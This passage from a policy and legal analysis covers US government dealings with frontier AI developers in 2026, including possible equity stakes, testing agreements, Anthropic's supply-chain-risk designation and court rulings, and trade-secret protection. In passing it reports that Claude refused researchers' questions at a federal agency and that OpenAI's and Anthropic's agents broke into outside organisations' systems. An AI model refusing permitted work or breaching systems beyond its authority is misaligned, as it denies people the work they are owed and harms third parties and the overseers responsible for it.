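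These roles can conflict even within one agency. Developers largely volunteer their models for government testing, and might stop if the testers reported every weakness to a regulator.

### Does the government own part of a lab?

By early December 2026 the government did not appear to hold shares in any leading AI developer, but it had invested in many other companies. The main precedent is its purchase of a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued this stake at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. The administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, many in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of the more unusual deals was untested.

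Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, described a proposal that surfaced in July and might have made OpenAI the next company in which the government held a stake. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. Trump has since said "I might" when TIME magazine asked about stakes in the two companies, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

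A stake would change the government's incentives, though its effect would depend on the penalty. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, 5% would be worth $70 billion. If the government fined the company $1 billion, its own shares might lose about

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million,

so it would still come out far ahead. But suppose it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a poorly guarded model, and the company lost a tenth of its value. The government's loss would be

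0.05 × 0.10 × $1.4 trillion = $7 billion,

with no fine to offset it. A government shareholder would therefore have most reason to avoid the measures that would do most to make a developer fix its security. It would also profit from stopping OpenAI's copiers, and Anthropic and Google could reasonably wonder whether it would work as hard for them. The government took no board seat at Intel, but that would not remove this financial interest.

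### What the initiatives of 2026 require

The administration launched several programmes in 2026 that affect how developers protect their models. Almost all the duties fall on officials.

| Initiative | What it provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other partners | Federal agencies; developers may decline |
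| NSPM-11, June | Help from security agencies in guarding frontier models | Federal agencies |
| CAISI testing agreements | Tests before and after a model's release | The agency and the developers that sign, within the terms they agree |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody, as a matter of law |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Recommendations to the President within 120 days | Its members |

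*New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the June order offers confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections to developers who give the government early access to their models. In June, officials had not yet decided what those protections would mean for weights and trade secrets, and developers could not tell from the order who would see their models or where the government would keep the results.

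The order also says explicitly that it creates no power to require a licence before release. Wiley thinks developers may feel obliged to take part anyway, because refusing could attract official scrutiny. Developers had reason for concern ten days later, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

Another part of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking, wire-fraud and identity-fraud cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Distillation does not obviously fall within that priority, though prosecutors could still try some of the same statutes against someone who opens accounts under false identities to distil a model.

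NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum to the national-security agencies, deals more directly with protection. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier-AI companies. The agencies could give a developer information it cannot buy, such as a warning that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers. However, the developer cannot sue for such a warning, because the memorandum instructs only officials.

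The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, relies on agreements that apply only to the companies that sign them. Its predecessor signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to examine their major models before and after release. The parties did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how the agreements protect secrets or what happens if either side breaks them.

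Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls and submit to outside audits. The listed controls mostly concern what a model might do, such as hacking or helping with weapons, rather than theft of the model. Still, an auditor checking whether a model could escape might also find weaknesses that a thief could use.

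Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If outside audits became normal, a defendant in a trade-secret case could argue that a developer without them had failed to take reasonable measures. The FTC could also treat a signatory's broken public promise as deceptive.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). After its first meeting, Clayton said the Force had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The Force cannot fine a company that ignores the accord. Its report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the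 announcement.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's reported charter includes considering whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Under California's law, a developer doesn't have to disclose a theft of weights if nobody gets hurt. A federal duty could close that gap, though creating one would probably require an act of Congress.

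The Force also includes officials who represent Washington's competing interests. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

### How Anthropic became a "supply-chain risk"

The Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

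Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be judging Claude too risky to buy in the first case but essential in the second.

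Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal determinations followed on 3 March.

The dispute was about Anthropic's terms of use, and this time the customer objecting to them was the American government. Nobody accused the company of guarding its weights badly, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared it for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Michael's four-page memorandum relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the government later accepted that the company did not have the access to do so.

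U.S. officials were condemning Chinese laboratories for breaking Anthropic's terms while punishing the company for insisting on other terms. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because the Pentagon was rejecting new terms, while the laboratories had allegedly broken existing ones by fraud. But the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without punishing Anthropic.

### Two courts reached opposite results

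The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Designation in late November | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

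Judge Rita Lin, who had also dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, decided the San Francisco case. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond before imposing the penalties. Lin cited the government's conduct as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the designation, and officials were later discussing work with its new model, Mythos.

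According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority reviewed the same events and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, not its public advocacy. The majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the statute requires before a designation, but the majority considered this harmless.

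Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

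The first piece of evidence was weak, because the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The general concern is still reasonable, because soldiers need to know whether a system will do what they ask. That concern justifies buying a different model for combat, but it is a much weaker reason to tell contractors which model they may use to write software for an unrelated part of a project.

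The ruling gives the government broad power over American suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against a domestic company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Seventeen former national-security officials warned the court that no company could keep its promises about safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

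On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

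Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion despite the designation. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors need to remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, Mondaq explains, but some may drop it earlier to avoid trouble.

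### Did Anthropic still get protection against copying?

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic kept the government's help against Chinese copiers despite the conflict. Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February, four days before Trump's order against it. The State Department's cable, the White House's accusation against Moonshot and the security agencies' September advisory all came after that order and named companies that Anthropic had accused.

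Officials also kept working with Anthropic on security. Government testers helped examine Fable before its launch in June, three months after the designation. Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump signed the accord with the company and five others.

This help required little of the government. Accusing Moonshot of theft served its policy towards China whether or not officials liked Anthropic, and none of the statements stopped the copying. Outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI warned Anthropic about threats as promptly as it warned OpenAI or Google. The known criminal cases involve secrets or conversations at those two companies, so there is no public evidence yet of how hard prosecutors would work for a developer the President had called "radical left".

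### What happens to secrets the government holds

A developer that works with the government may give it test results, security plans or a copy of the weights. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their jobs unless the law authorises the disclosure. A convicted employee loses their job and faces up to a year in prison and a fine.

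In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under this criminal statute, though it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. A developer can therefore challenge a planned disclosure if it finds out in time. If an official leaks a secret without warning, enforcing the statute depends on prosecutors being willing to charge a fellow government employee.

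Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer should mark its documents confidential and get officials to promise to keep them private.

Such a promise can also be worth money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can "take" a trade secret by disclosing it, just as it can take land for a road, and must then pay for it. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on pesticide research and had given the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell its pesticides. The agency could publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications.

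The result depended on what the law had told Monsanto when it handed the data over:

1. Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised nothing about secrecy. Monsanto had no good reason to expect it, so disclosure was not a taking.
2. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them or using them for competitors without permission. If the agency broke that guarantee, it would take Monsanto's property.
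3. From October 1978, the law said in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products, so there was again no taking.

The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law, was not a promise to Monsanto. A developer that relies on the Act when it hands over its weights may therefore be in the same weak position as a company that submitted data before 1972. The June order does mention confidentiality and intellectual property, but presidents normally specify that their orders cannot be enforced in court. A signed agreement that names the material, limits who may use it and requires its return would give the developer a much better claim.

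If Congress made developers hand over secrets before releasing a model, the government would compare itself to the pesticide agency in the third period. Developers could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat farmers' ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit granted in exchange for their property. A court would have to decide whether releasing a frontier model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides, and the hacking incidents of 2026 would give the government a good argument that it is more like selling pesticides.

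Compensation is a poor substitute for secrecy. *Monsanto* gives an owner a claim for money, usually after the disclosure, and a court might take years to value a model that could be obsolete by then. The claim would probably fail if foreign hackers stole the model from a federal computer, because the government would not have chosen to disclose it. Such a theft is a realistic danger, as the Office of Personnel Management revealed in 2015 that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

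The safest course is to keep the weights away from the government where possible. Testers can usually send questions to a model on the developer's own servers, but military customers often want a separate copy that the supplier cannot monitor. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the government version of Claude, which partners host, so it may have to rely on others to notice a theft there.

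### Tougher on foreign copiers?

Washington's interests may make it act more forcefully against foreigners who take from American developers. Events in 2026 partly support this. The FBI had an extra reason to pursue Abdulrahman Alfozan, because OpenAI's executives had met government officials in the room he allegedly bugged. The House committee approved the distillation bill unanimously, and intelligence agencies published findings about Chinese laboratories that would have carried less authority coming from the developers.

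In the autumn the government went further against at least one of the accused companies, DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes the federal restrictions on the company as another sign that officials are turning to supply-chain laws to deal with security risks. The restrictions show that Washington will act against DeepSeek, but they protect federal buyers by keeping a supplier out of government work. They do little for the American developers DeepSeek allegedly copied.

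But the same government held back DeepSeek's approved addition to the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In December 2025 Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Both decisions came from state interests, diplomatic in the first case and partly financial in the second, and both helped Chinese developers.

It is also unclear whether Washington's stake in the AI industry explains the tougher measures. Prosecutors pursued the Pangang Group for years over DuPont's white pigment, which has no comparable military importance. They charged Linwei Ding in March 2024, before most of the current partnerships existed. A general determination to stop Chinese industrial espionage would explain these cases just as well. The government's interest in AI probably explains the number of accusations in 2026 better than it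 explains the prosecutions, and it has not yet led to a penalty for distillation.

### Softer on American developers?

The opposite worry is that a government that depends on these companies will overlook their failings. Trump called the September accord "self-policing". In June he ruled out using his new testing programme to license models, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state regulation of AI. The lawsuits over unsafe testing and harm to users came from state governments, which have no national-security partnership with OpenAI to protect. By early December the known federal response was the FTC inquiry.

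Other explanations are plausible, however. Federal law imposes no general duty to protect weights, so federal officials have little to enforce. The administration also dislikes regulation in industries where it has no special interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against SolarWinds, an ordinary software company. Nobody has published evidence that officials found weak security at an AI developer and took no action because they needed the company.

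The government has also imposed harsh measures on Anthropic, a company it depended on. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after talks with the company had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. That dependence did not prevent the designation or the Fable letter. It may have provoked the designation, because a military that relies on a model has more to fear from the model's restrictions. The Pentagon's role as a customer also led Congress to demand security rules for the models the Pentagon buys. Those rules are stricter than anything the administration asks of developers in general.

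### Selective in both directions

The record best fits a government that acts selectively, mainly in its punishments. Abroad, it sanctioned Ding's small start-up but held off on listing DeepSeek. At home, Anthropic lost its government business over two contract restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the known federal consequences were questions and demands for documents.

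Anthropic's agents also breached outside organisations, but the Pentagon did not blacklist it for that. Hegseth's January policy required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", so in principle he would have had the same dispute with any supplier that refused. The appeals court accepted that explanation. But Lin's findings about retaliation are hard to dismiss, because the government went much further than changing suppliers required.

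The government seems to have been less selective about which labs it protected than about which it punished. It gave Anthropic the same kind of public support against Chinese laboratories as it gave Anthropic's American competitors, even while Anthropic was suing the administration. One reason may be that the government cannot easily defend American AI against China while leaving out one of the best American models. That reason would apply much less if the company copying Claude were an American start-up or came from a country that Washington was courting, and Anthropic might then get less support because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.
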